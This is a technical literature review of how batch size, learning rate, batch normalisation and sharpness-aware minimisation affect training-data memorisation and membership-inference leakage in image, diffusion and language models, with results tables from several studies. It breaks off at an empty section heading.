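An appendix to *The Secret Sharer* describes an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues planted a random sequence in the training text of small language models and varied the batch size from 16 to 1,024. The models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order and keeps a memory of what it has read. For each combination of batch size and network size, they trained ten models and averaged the exposure, which measures in bits how far the planted sequence stands out from its alternatives.

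| Network size | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 | Batch of 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 units | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| 100 units | 4.3 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| 150 units | 6.9 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| 200 units | 9.0 | 14.1 | 18.9 | 32.5 | 28.8 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
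| 250 units | 6.4 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 35.4 | 31.2 | 26.0 | 24.4 |

With 100 units, exposure rose from 4.3 to 23.2. At 4.3, the planted sequence ranks among the most likely 5% of alternatives, and at 23.2, among the most likely one in ten million.

Models with the same number of units trained for the same number of epochs and reached nearly the same training and test loss, so the large-batch models did not see the sequence more often or have a noticeably larger train-test gap. This makes the experiment more informative about privacy than most comparisons of batch size, where test accuracy changes too.

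In the larger networks, exposure rose with batch size and then fell. With 250 units, it climbed from 6.4 to 35.4 at a batch size of 128, then dropped to 24.4 at 1,024. It possibly fell because the runs with the largest batches made 64 times fewer updates than those with the smallest, which may have been enough to learn ordinary text but not an unrelated random sequence. Chance could also play a part, since the table doesn't show how much the ten models varied.

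Carlini and colleagues don't say whether they changed the learning rate along with the batch size. If they kept it fixed, gradient noise was much weaker in the large-batch runs, which could then have ended in sharper minima under both the escape and stability theories. If they raised it in proportion to batch size, the ratio of the two stayed the same, and the results would be evidence against any theory based on that ratio alone. They also didn't measure sharpness, so the experiment can't show whether it was related to the rise in exposure.

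Small batches gave less memorisation of the planted sequence, even though each appearance of the sequence has a larger direct effect on the weights when the batch is small. An update averages the gradients in its batch, so with plain SGD and a fixed learning rate, one appearance in a batch of 16 contributes 64 times as much to the weight change as one appearance in a batch of 1,024. Small batches may still give less memorisation because the model also goes through 64 times as many updates on other text before the sequence appears again, and those updates can undo what it learned from the sequence.

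Other training choices made less difference. Carlini and colleagues tried six optimisers and drew batches either by shuffling the data or by sampling with replacement. They found no statistically significant differences in exposure once they compared models at the same test accuracy, using earlier checkpoints of the more accurate models.

### Copied images

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It learns to do this from training images with noise added. For a finite training set, the best possible solution has an exact formula, and a model that matched it would only produce copies of its training images. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) tested how close trained models come to this solution. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third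 of its distance to the second nearest.

A standard model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images produced no copies. To get enough copying to study, Gu and colleagues used subsets of 1,000 and 2,000 images and trained for ten times as many epochs as usual. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and kept the number of epochs fixed.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Copies, 1,000 training images | Copies, 2,000 training images |
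| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.00005 | 89.5% | 56.7% |
| 256 | 0.0001 | 90.9% | 60.4% |
| 512 | 0.0002 | 92.1% | 60.9% |
| 768 | 0.0003 | 92.1% | 63.3% |
| 896 | 0.00035 | 92.8% | 62.0% |

Copying rose by about 3 points with 1,000 images and 5 points with 2,000. With 10,000 generated images per model, the sampling error is about half a point or less. But two runs with the same settings could differ by more than that, and the figures include no measure of variation between runs.

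The increase in copying is hard to reconcile with the theory that the ratio of learning rate to batch size determines which minimum training reaches, because the ratio was the same in every row. It is at least as hard to reconcile with the stability theory, because raising both settings together near the edge of stability should lead to flatter minima, and copying should then have fallen if flat minima memorise less.

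The experiment is weak evidence against the ratio theory for batches that are a small share of the data, because its own batches were a large share of the training set. The noise from choosing which images go into a batch disappears as the batch approaches the full dataset. With sampling without replacement, this noise was about eight times weaker at a batch size of 896 than at 128 for 1,000 training images, and 1.7 times weaker for 2,000, even though the ratio was constant. Diffusion training also adds fresh random noise to each image, and the gradient noise this causes does not disappear with larger batches in the same way, so the total gradient noise fell by less.

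Scatter in the final weights probably doesn't explain why copying increased with batch size in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Small batches leave the weights more scattered around the minimum, which could blur the details of each example, but the experiment used weights averaged over many updates, which removes much of this scatter. In a separate test at a batch size of 512, turning the averaging off reduced copying only slightly, from 92.1% to 90.2% with 1,000 images and from 60.9% to 59.2% with 2,000.

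Batch size had one of the weaker effects on copying in this study. A weight decay of 0.05 reduced copying from 92.1% to 13.8% with 1,000 images, and from 60.9% to almost nothing with 2,000. Giving each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label raised copying from zero to more than 65%.

### Repeated passages in language models

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained language models with one billion weights on about 83 billion tokens. Most of the text came from educational web pages, and 2% from public-domain books. The book text included groups of 500 passages, and each passage in a group appeared the same set number of times, from 1 to 128. Every run used the same total number of tokens and the same proportion of book text in each batch.

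After training, they gave each model the first 500 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the next 500 tokens of the original. Their main score, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Two unrelated passages score about 0.18.

Larger batches led to more recall, mostly for passages repeated more than 32 times. The gap in scores between the smallest and largest batch reached 0.15, which Xu and colleagues estimate at about 90 of the 500 tokens. With the smallest batch, doubling the repetitions from 64 to 128 raised the score from 0.52 to 0.74, a somewhat larger effect than going from the smallest batch to the largest. With the smallest batch, passages that appeared up to eight times scored about the same as unrelated text.

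| Tokens per batch | Updates | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 million | 170,005 | 18.71 |
| 1 million | 85,002 | 18.75 |
| 1.5 million | 56,668 | 20.74 |
| 2 million | 42,501 | 22.86 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The model trained with the largest batch was worse at predicting ordinary text but better at reproducing repeated passages. In the LSTM experiment, by contrast, the test loss stayed nearly the same.

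Xu and colleagues list one peak learning rate, 0.0003, for the one-billion-weight model and don't mention adjusting it for batch size. If they left it unchanged, the largest-batch run made a quarter as many updates without a higher learning rate to compensate. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 3.1 million tokens for a run of this length, so a well-tuned run with a batch of 2 million tokens should have had little or no increase in perplexity. The higher perplexity is therefore more likely to come from poor tuning than from the batch size, and the extra recall might have the same cause.

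Fewer updates could increase recall by reducing forgetting. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked the loss on memorised sequences during the training of Pythia, a family of open language models. They found that updates from other data counteract the memorisation of duplicated passages, and that this forgetting explains why such passages need so many repetitions. In the smallest-batch run of Xu and colleagues, a passage repeated 128 times would appear about once every 1,300 updates, compared with about once every 330 in the largest-batch run. If the updates are similar in size, the large-batch model has less opportunity to forget the passage between appearances, regardless of how sharp the minimum is.

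### Higher learning rates

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that higher learning rates increased memorisation when they fine-tuned language models on sensitive records. If flat minima protect privacy, higher rates should have reduced it, because they rule out sharp minima. The records were student essays containing personal details, synthetic job applications, and clinical cases with invented patient identifiers added. For the applications and clinical cases, they tested the model without showing it the document. For example, a model given only a patient's identifier could reliably name the diagnosis only if it had memorised it.

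They measured how well several scores could separate sensitive details in the training data from similar details in other documents. One of these scores, the target reference advantage, needs a second model:

1. Split the records randomly into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half, with the same settings.
3. For a detail in the first half, subtract its log-probability under the second model from its log-probability under the first.

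Both models can learn what phone numbers look like or how symptoms relate to diagnoses, so these general patterns mostly cancel out. The remaining difference estimates the effect of training on that record. This is the same comparison as in Feldman's memorisation score, but it uses two models instead of thousands, so the estimate is noisier.

When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped each run at its lowest validation loss, higher learning rates led to more memorisation on all three datasets. On the essays and clinical cases, higher rates also gave more memorisation at the same training loss, so a closer fit to the training data does not fully explain the effect there. The difference at matched training loss was clearest in the model's probability of the sensitive detail and smaller in the target reference advantage.

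Runs with the same training loss can still have different test losses. Averaged over all the training data, the target reference advantage equals the test loss minus the training loss, so if a run with a higher learning rate has the same training loss but a worse test loss, it must memorise more on average. A comparison that matched both losses, as in the LSTM experiment, would show whether a higher learning rate affects memorisation apart from its effect on the losses.

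Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that a larger step makes the model memorise more of an example each time it appears, while the model learns the patterns shared between records at either learning rate. They acknowledge in their conclusion that they could not explain why lower learning rates led to less memorisation. Step size alone doesn't settle the question, because a low-rate run can make up for smaller steps by taking more of them, and would need to do so to reach the same training loss.

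### Why large steps can prevent copying

Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, give a theoretical reason to expect less memorisation at high learning rates, at least in diffusion models. Such a model learns a function called the score, which gives the direction and distance to move a noisy point towards likely data. Suppose the training set is just two numbers, −1 and 1, and the added noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The score that minimises the training loss is then

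$$s(y) = \frac{\tanh(y/\sigma^2) - y}{\sigma^2}$$

Halfway between the two training points, its slope is $1/\sigma^4 - 1/\sigma^2$, which is 12 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and 9,900 when $\sigma = 0.1$. Close to the training points, the slope at $\sigma = 0.1$ is about −100. A model that copies its training data must therefore represent a function whose slope changes sharply between examples.

Wu and colleagues prove that any network that closely reproduces this function is at a sharp minimum of the training loss. A high learning rate $\eta$ makes such a minimum unstable because its curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. When the noise is small enough and the learning rate is above roughly $\sigma^2$, training therefore can't settle arbitrarily close to the copying solution. The argument also holds for full-batch descent, so it depends on step size and not on gradient noise.

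The proof covers one-dimensional data and two-layer networks. The paper's experiments also support the link between learning rate and memorisation in higher dimensions. The theorem rules out near-perfect copying but doesn't predict how much partial copying remains, so it doesn't directly conflict with the small increase that Gu and colleagues found.

Wu and Ustaomeroglu may have reached opposite conclusions for several reasons, the most convincing of which is that their models minimise different loss functions. Diffusion models minimise squared error, whose curvature does not vanish when the model fits its data, while fine-tuned language models minimise cross-entropy, which flattens as the fit improves. For a choice between two tokens, the curvature of cross-entropy is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. This product falls from 0.25 when $p$ is 50%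 to about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. Once a language model is nearly certain of a memorised phone number, that number adds little curvature, so the stability limit no longer prevents memorisation.

The inputs also differ. A copying model may have to produce very different outputs for two slightly different noisy images, which makes its function steep. A language model asked about two patients receives two distinct identifiers, so it may be able to store both answers without such a steep function.

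A third difference is the stage of training. The theorem concerns where training can settle in the long run. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mostly compared models at their lowest validation loss, which fine-tuning can reach within a few epochs. A high learning rate might speed up memorisation early on and still prevent the most extreme forms of it later. Training the same model on the same records with both loss functions, and measuring memorisation throughout, would help distinguish these explanations.

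### Batch normalisation

With batch normalisation, the network's output for one example depends on the rest of the batch during training, so batch size can affect memorisation in another way. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, trained image classifiers with and without batch normalisation on data that included wrongly labelled images. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising it. Networks with batch normalisation fitted more of these labels, and in fewer epochs. They still memorised more when Doan and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same number of updates or the same test loss.

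Batch normalisation also made the networks easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUC of the likelihood-ratio attack by at least 3 percentage points on average when 1% of the images came from another source, and by at least 4 points when 5% did.

Doan and colleagues explain this by calculating how much one update increases the network's preference for an outlier's label. Suppose a unit's outputs have a spread of $s$ over the batch, and the outlier lies $t$ standard deviations from the mean. The layer then multiplies the normalised output by a learned scale $\gamma$. If the outlier has little in common with the other examples, batch normalisation multiplies the increase by about

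$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{s}\right)^2\left(1 - \frac{1+t^2}{B}\right)^2$$

The first factor tends to grow during training, because outliers the network has not yet fitted increase $\gamma$, while ordinary examples mostly determine $s$. The second factor is always below one and depends on the batch size. In a small batch, an outlier weakens its own effect by shifting the mean and spread that the layer uses to normalise it.

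| Batch size | Second factor, outlier at 3 standard deviations | Second factor, outlier at 5 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 256 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 1,024 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Large batches therefore remove an effect that slows the learning of outliers, which could make networks memorise more even if their minima were no sharper. Keskar's networks all used batch normalisation, so the effect may be present in similar experiments. It probably doesn't explain the results for language models, which normally use other kinds of normalisation or none. In image networks, Hoffer and colleagues' ghost batch normalisation would keep the second factor constant, because it normalises over groups of a fixed size.

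The study also complicates the link between flatness and privacy. Doan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which normalisation leads to flatter minima, but note that a study of the Hessian disputes the related claim that normalisation smooths the loss. If networks with batch normalisation do reach flatter minima, then in this case the flatter networks memorise outliers more. A fair comparison of their sharpness would require a measure that does not depend on the scale of the weights.

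Doan and colleagues reduced memorisation without removing the layer by adding a term to the training loss that penalises the ratio $\gamma/s$. The network's accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to almost zero, while its accuracy on the other examples stayed close to 100%.

### Other differences between the runs

All three batch-size studies kept the amount of data processed fixed, so their large-batch runs made fewer updates. Matching the number of updates instead would have meant training the large-batch models on each example more often, which can also affect memorisation.

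Researchers who plant examples in the training data must also decide whether to keep their number or their share of each batch constant as batch size changes. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a study of how language models learn invented facts, compared batches of 32 and 1,024 sequences with the same number of planted sequences in each. In the larger batch, the planted text shrank to roughly 0.1% of the background text, so it had less influence on each update. Memorisation remained stronger than the two kinds of generalisation tested, but the study compares the sizes of these effects only within one batch size. Keeping the planted share constant, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids this dilution but means that a larger batch contains more planted passages.

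Several copies of the same example may also land in one batch. If two copies are in separate updates, the model has already learned something from the first by the time it is trained on the second, so the second gradient is usually smaller. If both are in the same batch, both gradients are computed before the model learns from either copy. This could matter in small datasets. If a sentence is planted ten times among 50,000 examples, each copy shares its batch of 5,000 with 0.9 other copies on average. The effect can hardly explain the results of Xu and colleagues, where each copy of even a passage repeated 128 times would share the largest batch with another copy only about 0.3% of the time, if the copies were spread at random.

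The stopping rule can also change how much memorisation an experiment measures. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising after the validation loss reached its lowest point, and levelled off only after about ten times as many epochs. Runs with different batch sizes that learn at different speeds will be at different points on this curve after the same number of epochs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of model trained on tables of records. On some datasets, copying levelled off after about 500 epochs in one model but kept fluctuating for up to 4,000 in the other, although both ended at similar levels. Stopping both at 500 epochs could have made a difference in speed look like a difference in how much they memorise.

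Stopping at the lowest validation loss can still allow memorisation, because ordinary examples determine when training reaches that point. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 examples whose answers were random four-digit numbers into a training set of 2,000. The model memorised those numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 examples alone. Those 20 examples contained no general pattern to learn, so training on them alone gave the lowest validation loss after one epoch. In the mixture, the other examples kept improving the validation loss for several more epochs, and in each epoch the model trained on the random numbers again. A batch size or learning rate that delays the lowest validation loss could increase memorisation in the same way.

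### Designs that could isolate sharpness

Planted examples let an experimenter hold more things constant than ordinary training data does. Suppose two runs each make 20,000 updates with plain SGD at the same learning rate, one with batches of 32 sentences and the other with batches of 1,024. A planted sentence appears in the same 100 updates of each run, and the rest of the text is always new to the model. In the large batches, the experimenter multiplies the planted sentence's loss by 32 so that it has the same weight in the averaged gradient as in the small batches.

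The planted sentence then appears equally often in both runs and changes the weights by about the same amount each time, and the model has the same number of updates between appearances in which to forget it. If the large-batch model still memorises the sentence more, lower gradient noise or a sharper minimum becomes a more plausible explanation. The large-batch run would still train on 32 times as much ordinary text, so the experiment would work best on a task where extra text no longer improves the model.

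That design would separate sharpness from forgetting but not from gradient noise. An experimenter could separate sharpness from gradient noise by changing the sharpness while keeping the batch size and learning rate fixed. In the full-batch CIFAR-10 runs of Geiping and colleagues, an explicit gradient penalty replaced most of the regularising effect of small batches, which suggests one way to do this. Full-batch networks could be trained with different strengths of the penalty, for the same number of updates and at the same learning rate. This would vary the sharpness without changing how often the network sees each image. The penalty also improves test accuracy, so the comparison should cover planted mislabelled images as well as averages, and match the networks on training and test loss where possible.

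A test that takes less compute is to repeat training with identical settings but different starting weights and batch orders, which lead to slightly different minima. If sharpness affects memorisation, the sharper networks should memorise more of the same planted examples, and batch size, learning rate and number of updates can't explain the difference because they are the same in every run. The test needs a measure of sharpness that doesn't change when the weights are rescaled, and enough variation in sharpness between runs to detect an effect.

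## Membership attacks on models trained to be flatter or sharper

Kim, Royset and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) were more accurate on new data than networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and usually easier to attack. If flat minima hold less detail about individual examples, the SAM networks should have been harder to attack. ThePaper was first titled *On Memorization and Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, and they later revised it and retitled it *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*.

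### Attacks on SAM networks

Kim and colleagues used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two sets of records. Purchase-100 contains shopping histories, and Texas-100 contains hospital stays, which the network uses to predict the main procedure each patient had. The researchers trained 16-layer convolutional networks on the images and four-layer fully connected networks on the records, with a SAM search radius of 0.1.

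Their simplest attacks send one example to the network and compare a score, such as the network's confidence, with a threshold. The attacker knows which examples in half of the data were members and uses that half to set the threshold. A multi-query attack sends many altered copies of the example (for an image, 162 shifted and mirrored copies) and counts how many the network labels correctly. Randomly guessing whether an example was a member is right 50% of the time.

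| Dataset | Test accuracy, SGD / SAM | Best single-query attack, SGD / SAM | Multi-query attack, SGD / SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.9% / 82.0% | 76.7% / 79.1% | 69.2% / 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.9% / 96.5% | 59.1% / 61.3% | 56.4% / 54.0% |
| Purchase-100 (one run) | 85.5% / 85.5% | 67.1% / 67.5% | 65.6% / 66.1% |
| Texas-100 | 50.7% / 51.5% | 64.1% / 67.4% | 63.6% / 66.3% |

On all four datasets, the single-query attacks did better against networks trained with SAM, though the difference on Purchase-100 is too small to mean much. On the two image datasets, the multi-query attack did worse against SAM networks, so SAM may give some protection against an attacker who sees only the predicted labels. The multi-query attack may do worse because a SAM network classifies altered copies of unseen images more accurately, which makes those images look more like members.

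Kim and colleagues also ran the likelihood-ratio attack, using 256 networks they trained on random halves of the data. On CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC was 73.0% against models trained with SGD and 76.4% against models trained with SAM. Test accuracy was also higher with SAM, at 93.1% compared with 92.3% for SGD.

They repeated this with a weaker attacker, who can train networks only without the target example. They also tried the RMIA attack, which checks whether the network fits the target unusually well compared with many other examples. The next table gives the weaker attacker's results. Test accuracy is lower than before because each network trained on half of the available examples.

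| Dataset | Test accuracy, SGD / SAM | Likelihood-ratio AUC, SGD / SAM | Members it identifies at 0.1% false positives, SGD / SAM | RMIA AUC, SGD / SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% / 69.1% | 76.2% / 77.8% | 16.9% / 19.4% | 86.8% / 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% / 93.1% | 54.1% / 58.7% | 4.1% / 7.0% | 69.4% / 72.7% |
| Purchase-100 | 76.5% / 77.4% | 52.9% / 53.7% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 68.7% / 70.2% |
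| Texas-100 | 46.9% / 49.2% | 56.9% / 61.7% | 0.8% / 2.6% | 74.8% / 78.8% |

For CIFAR-10, with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, the likelihood-ratio attack would correctly identify about 1,000 members of the SGD network's training set and about 1,750 of the SAM network's. It would wrongly flag about 25 non-members for each network.

Two variants of SAM gave similar results, as did two other network designs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SAM barely changed test accuracy, from 78.4% to 78.7%, but the best attack improved from 74.3% to 77.5%.

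### Deliberately sharp minima

If flatness causes the extra leakage, sharper minima should leak less. Kim and colleagues tested this with an optimiser that minimises

$$L(w) - \beta \max_{\lVert d \rVert \le \rho} L(w + d)$$

The minus sign rewards a high loss near the current weights. On CIFAR-100, the Hessian's eigenvalues summed to 84 with SAM, 308 with SGD and 1,557 with the sharp optimiser, which therefore found sharper minima by this measure. Switching from SGD to the sharp optimiser lowered the accuracy of a confidence attack from 77.19% to 59.69% and test accuracy from 80.30% to 76.14%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered attack accuracy from 59.37% to 52.86% and test accuracy from 96.0% to 92.9%.

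However, the sharp network also fitted its training data less well. The appendix that checks its sharpness doesn't give its training accuracy, but the first version of the paper does. The objective in that version has an extra term that rewards a nonzero training loss. Kim and colleagues show that, with one setting, this objective is equivalent to the formula above with the $\beta$ they used for CIFAR-100. The test accuracy and attack results in the two versions match to two decimal places.

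| Training on CIFAR-100 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best single-query attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 99.98% | 80.30% | 77.0% |
| SAM | 99.98% | 81.60% | 79.3% |
| Sharp, extra term 0.1 | 96.39% | 76.48% | 62.2% |
| Sharp, extra term 0.3 (the network above) | 93.21% | 76.14% | 59.7% |
| Sharp, extra term 0.5 | 89.56% | 74.44% | 58.4% |
| Sharp, extra term 0.7 | 76.42% | 67.04% | 54.3% |
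| SELENA | 80.31% | 76.92% | 55.2% |

SELENA is a privacy defence that trains several networks on different parts of the data and then trains a final network to imitate them. This final network had better test accuracy and privacy than the sharp network, though SELENA does not train for sharp minima.

The train-test gap can't explain why the attack became much weaker. With the extra term at 0.1, the gap was 19.9 points, about the same as SGD's 19.7. An attacker who only checked whether the network classified an image correctly would therefore guess membership correctly about 60% of the time against either network. Also using the network's confidence raises this to 77% against the SGD network, which is nearly certain about its training images, but adds only about two points against the sharp network.

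Stopping training early has a similar effect without changing the objective. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 at several points during training. At the end, with 100% training accuracy, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 18.3% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. At an earlier checkpoint with 93.6% training accuracy, it identified 4.6%, although the train-test gap was only two points smaller.

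The sharpness may be a by-product of the incomplete fit. The cross-entropy loss becomes flatter as a network grows more certain of the correct labels, so an optimiser that rewards sharpness can increase it by leaving the network unsure about its training images. The reverse test is therefore poor evidence that sharpness itself protects against membership attacks.

The same relation complicates the SAM result, because a network can flatten its loss by becoming more certain about its training images, which would also make them easier to detect. Comparing SAM and SGD networks with equal training loss, not just equal training accuracy, would help rule this out.

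### Why a more accurate network can leak more

Kim and colleagues attribute the SAM result to two effects. Models trained with SAM are better at recognising rare subgroups from a few examples, which raises test accuracy but makes them rely on those examples. Their outputs on unseen data also vary less, which makes members easier to distinguish from non-members.

They tested the first step by asking how many training images each CIFAR-100 test image depends on. Feldman and Zhang had already estimated how much each training image affects the prediction for each test image. For a test image $i$, let $p_{ij}$ be training image $j$'s share of the total influence from the 500 training images in the same category. The entropy is

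$$-\sum_{j} p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

It is 0 if a single training image has all the influence, and about 6.2 if all 500 have equal shares.

Kim and colleagues sorted the 10,000 test images into five groups by this entropy. The lowest group contained 1,924 images, such as a white tiger with a near-duplicate in the training set. SAM's advantage over SGD was largest in this group and minimal for the 2,153 images whose predictions didn't depend on any one training image. Averaging the weights over many epochs, which also tends to reach flatter minima, gave the same pattern.

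This fits Feldman's argument that accuracy on rare cases requires memorisation. But images whose classification doesn't depend on any particular training example are probably mostly easy, which leaves little room for improvement. A method that improved accuracy by some means other than memorisation could therefore show the same pattern.

One of their theorems shows how learning a rare subgroup can raise accuracy. In a linear model, an unseen member of the subgroup shares a useful signal of strength $A$ with the rest of the subgroup and has a misleading resemblance of strength $B$ to the majority. The model classifies it correctly if $A$ is larger than $B$. If $B$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, raising $A$ from 1 to 1.5 raises accuracy on the subgroup from 50% to 75%, while accuracy on the majority stays the same. The theorem applies to any model with a larger $A$, and the evidence that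 SAM produces such a model comes from the experiments.

Their privacy theorem deals with the second step for linear models that fit every training label exactly. Many sets of weights can do this, and a sharpness penalty affects which one training produces.

1. The fit is exact, so the outputs on training examples equal their labels, with or without the penalty.
2. The outputs on unseen examples follow a bell curve centred on zero. A small enough penalty makes this curve narrower, with a probability that approaches one as the number of dimensions grows.
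3. An attacker who flags large outputs as members can therefore catch the same number of members while wrongly flagging fewer non-members.

Suppose the members' outputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty reduces the standard deviation for non-members from 0.8 to 0.6. With the best threshold in each case, the results are:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
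| Threshold on the size of the output | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Members flagged | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| Non-members flagged | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Attack advantage | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Members flagged at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.8% | 4.8% |

The model can generalise better at the same time. If the labels of unseen examples also have a standard deviation of 1 and the outputs are independent of them, the average squared error on new data falls from $1 + 0.8^2 = 1.64$ to $1 + 0.6^2 = 1.36$. The train-test gap shrinks by the same amount because the training error is zero in both cases, yet the attack advantage more than doubles.

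This doesn't contradict the result of Yeom and colleagues, who proved that the train-test gap equals the advantage of one particular attack, in which the attacker answers "member" whenever the network classifies an example correctly. That attack did get slightly weaker with SAM on CIFAR-100. Based on the training and test accuracies, it should be correct 59.8% of the time against the network trained with SGD and 59.2% against the one trained with SAM. Other attacks use the network's confidence, and they can improve while this one gets worse.

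Average memorisation, as Feldman defines it, equals the train-test gap, so SAM reduced it on CIFAR-100 even though the confidence attacks improved. On Texas-100, however, SAM widened the gap, raising training accuracy from 78.3% to 81.2% and test accuracy by only half a point. Ordinary overfitting therefore explains at least part of the extra leakage there.

The theorem's attacker looks only at the size of the output, so it may be weaker than a real one. If a model reproduces real-valued training labels exactly, an attacker who knows an example's label could check whether the output matches it. This would identify the members whether or not training included a sharpness penalty. Deep classifiers also don't give fixed outputs on their training data, so SAM could change the outputs for members as well as non-members.

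*Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022) independently supports the idea that variance matters separately. It applied causal analysis to six membership attacks and found that the bias and variance of training govern both generalisation and attack accuracy. The analysis refuted 7 of 18 proposed causes of successful attacks, and the contribution of the remaining causes varied by attack. That variation makes it less surprising that SAM helped the single-query attacks on images but hindered the multi-query one.

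### Flatness and regularisation as defences

Some evidence suggests that flatter minima protect privacy. *Privacy Risk for anisotropic Langevin dynamics using relative entropy bounds* (2023) develops a theory in which flatter minima can lower privacy risk. It tests the theory on 1,000 clothing images, using a network with ten hidden units. After 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, the estimates imply that an attacker could gain an advantage of at least 0.30 with batches of 500 and at least 0.35 with batches of 1,000.

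The paper links this difference to flatness by citing earlier work in which smaller batches favoured flatter minima. Gradient noise is an equally good explanation. A batch of 1,000 is the full dataset here, so it has no sampling noise. With batches of 500, sampling noise scatters the final weights, which would protect privacy even if both minima were equally flat.

Experiments that add flatness-seeking methods to ordinary training have found little or no protection. Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility*, added a series of techniques to image classifiers one at a time and attacked the networks after each addition. These were the last two steps:

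| Technique added | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack AUC | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before both | 91.6% | 0.63 | 89.4% | 0.64 |
| Weight averaging | 91.6% | 0.63 | 90.4% | 0.66 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 92.3% | 0.65 | 91.1% | 0.66 |

These changes are small, and the effect of each technique may depend on those already in use. But neither technique reduced the AUC on either dataset, even though the train-test gap shrank at every step. On colour-biased versions of the datasets, the AUC with sharpness-aware training rose by 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

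Hassanpour and colleagues also found that switching to the batch size that gave the best accuracy, 64, raised the attack AUC on CIFAR-100 from 0.59 to 0.64. On CIFAR-10, where the best size was 32, the AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.54. Standardising the weights had the largest effect, raising the CIFAR-10 AUC to 0.67 with hardly any change in accuracy.

Flatness-seeking methods have also made little difference to attacks on models trained with differential privacy. *Privacy-preserving Fine-tuning of Large Language Models through Flatness* (2024) added a weight-flattening method to private training and reported attack accuracies very similar to those for other private methods with the same privacy guarantee. The flattening was meant to recover some of the model accuracy lost in private training, so these results don't count against the method.

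Data augmentation has a much larger effect than any of these methods. In the experiments of Rahmani and colleagues, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 19.6% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate when the network trained on unaltered images. Randomly cropping the images reduced this to 0.7% and raised test accuracy from 76.6% to 84.3%. Combining all their augmentation methods reduced it to 0.2% and raised test accuracy to 89.2%.

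That last figure may understate the risk. An attacker who trained comparison networks with the same augmentations did worse than one who ignored the augmentations, which suggests that much stronger attacks on these networks are possible. Augmentation also reduced training accuracy on the original images to about 95%, so this network, like Kim's sharp network, fitted its training images less closely.

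Rahmani and colleagues then compared more than 1,000 networks with the same architecture and training images. The train-test gap was the best predictor of how many members the attack identified. Among networks with the same gap, attack success still varied up to tenfold, and the more accurate networks tended to leak more. SAM raises test accuracy while training accuracy stays near 100%. This shrinks the gap, which predicts less leakage, but the higher accuracy is associated with more. In Kim's experiments, the smaller gap did not protect the SAM networks from the confidence attacks.

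Label smoothing can also make a model both more accurate and more vulnerable to membership attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reported this before the work on SAM. Khalil and colleagues found the same on Purchase-100, where label smoothing raised test accuracy from 87.5% to 88.5% and the attack AUC from 57.3% to 59.4%. They suggest that label smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the network's predictions for its training examples.

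Penalising large weights can instead reduce leakage. With a moderate penalty, Khalil and colleagues raised test accuracy on Purchase-100 to 89.3% and reduced the attack's AUC to 53.3%. The 2020 study had classed the same technique as ineffective, so the result may depend on the strength of the penalty, the network or the attack. Better generalisation can come with either more or less leakage, depending on how the method changes the network's outputs on its training examples.

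### Curvature around single examples

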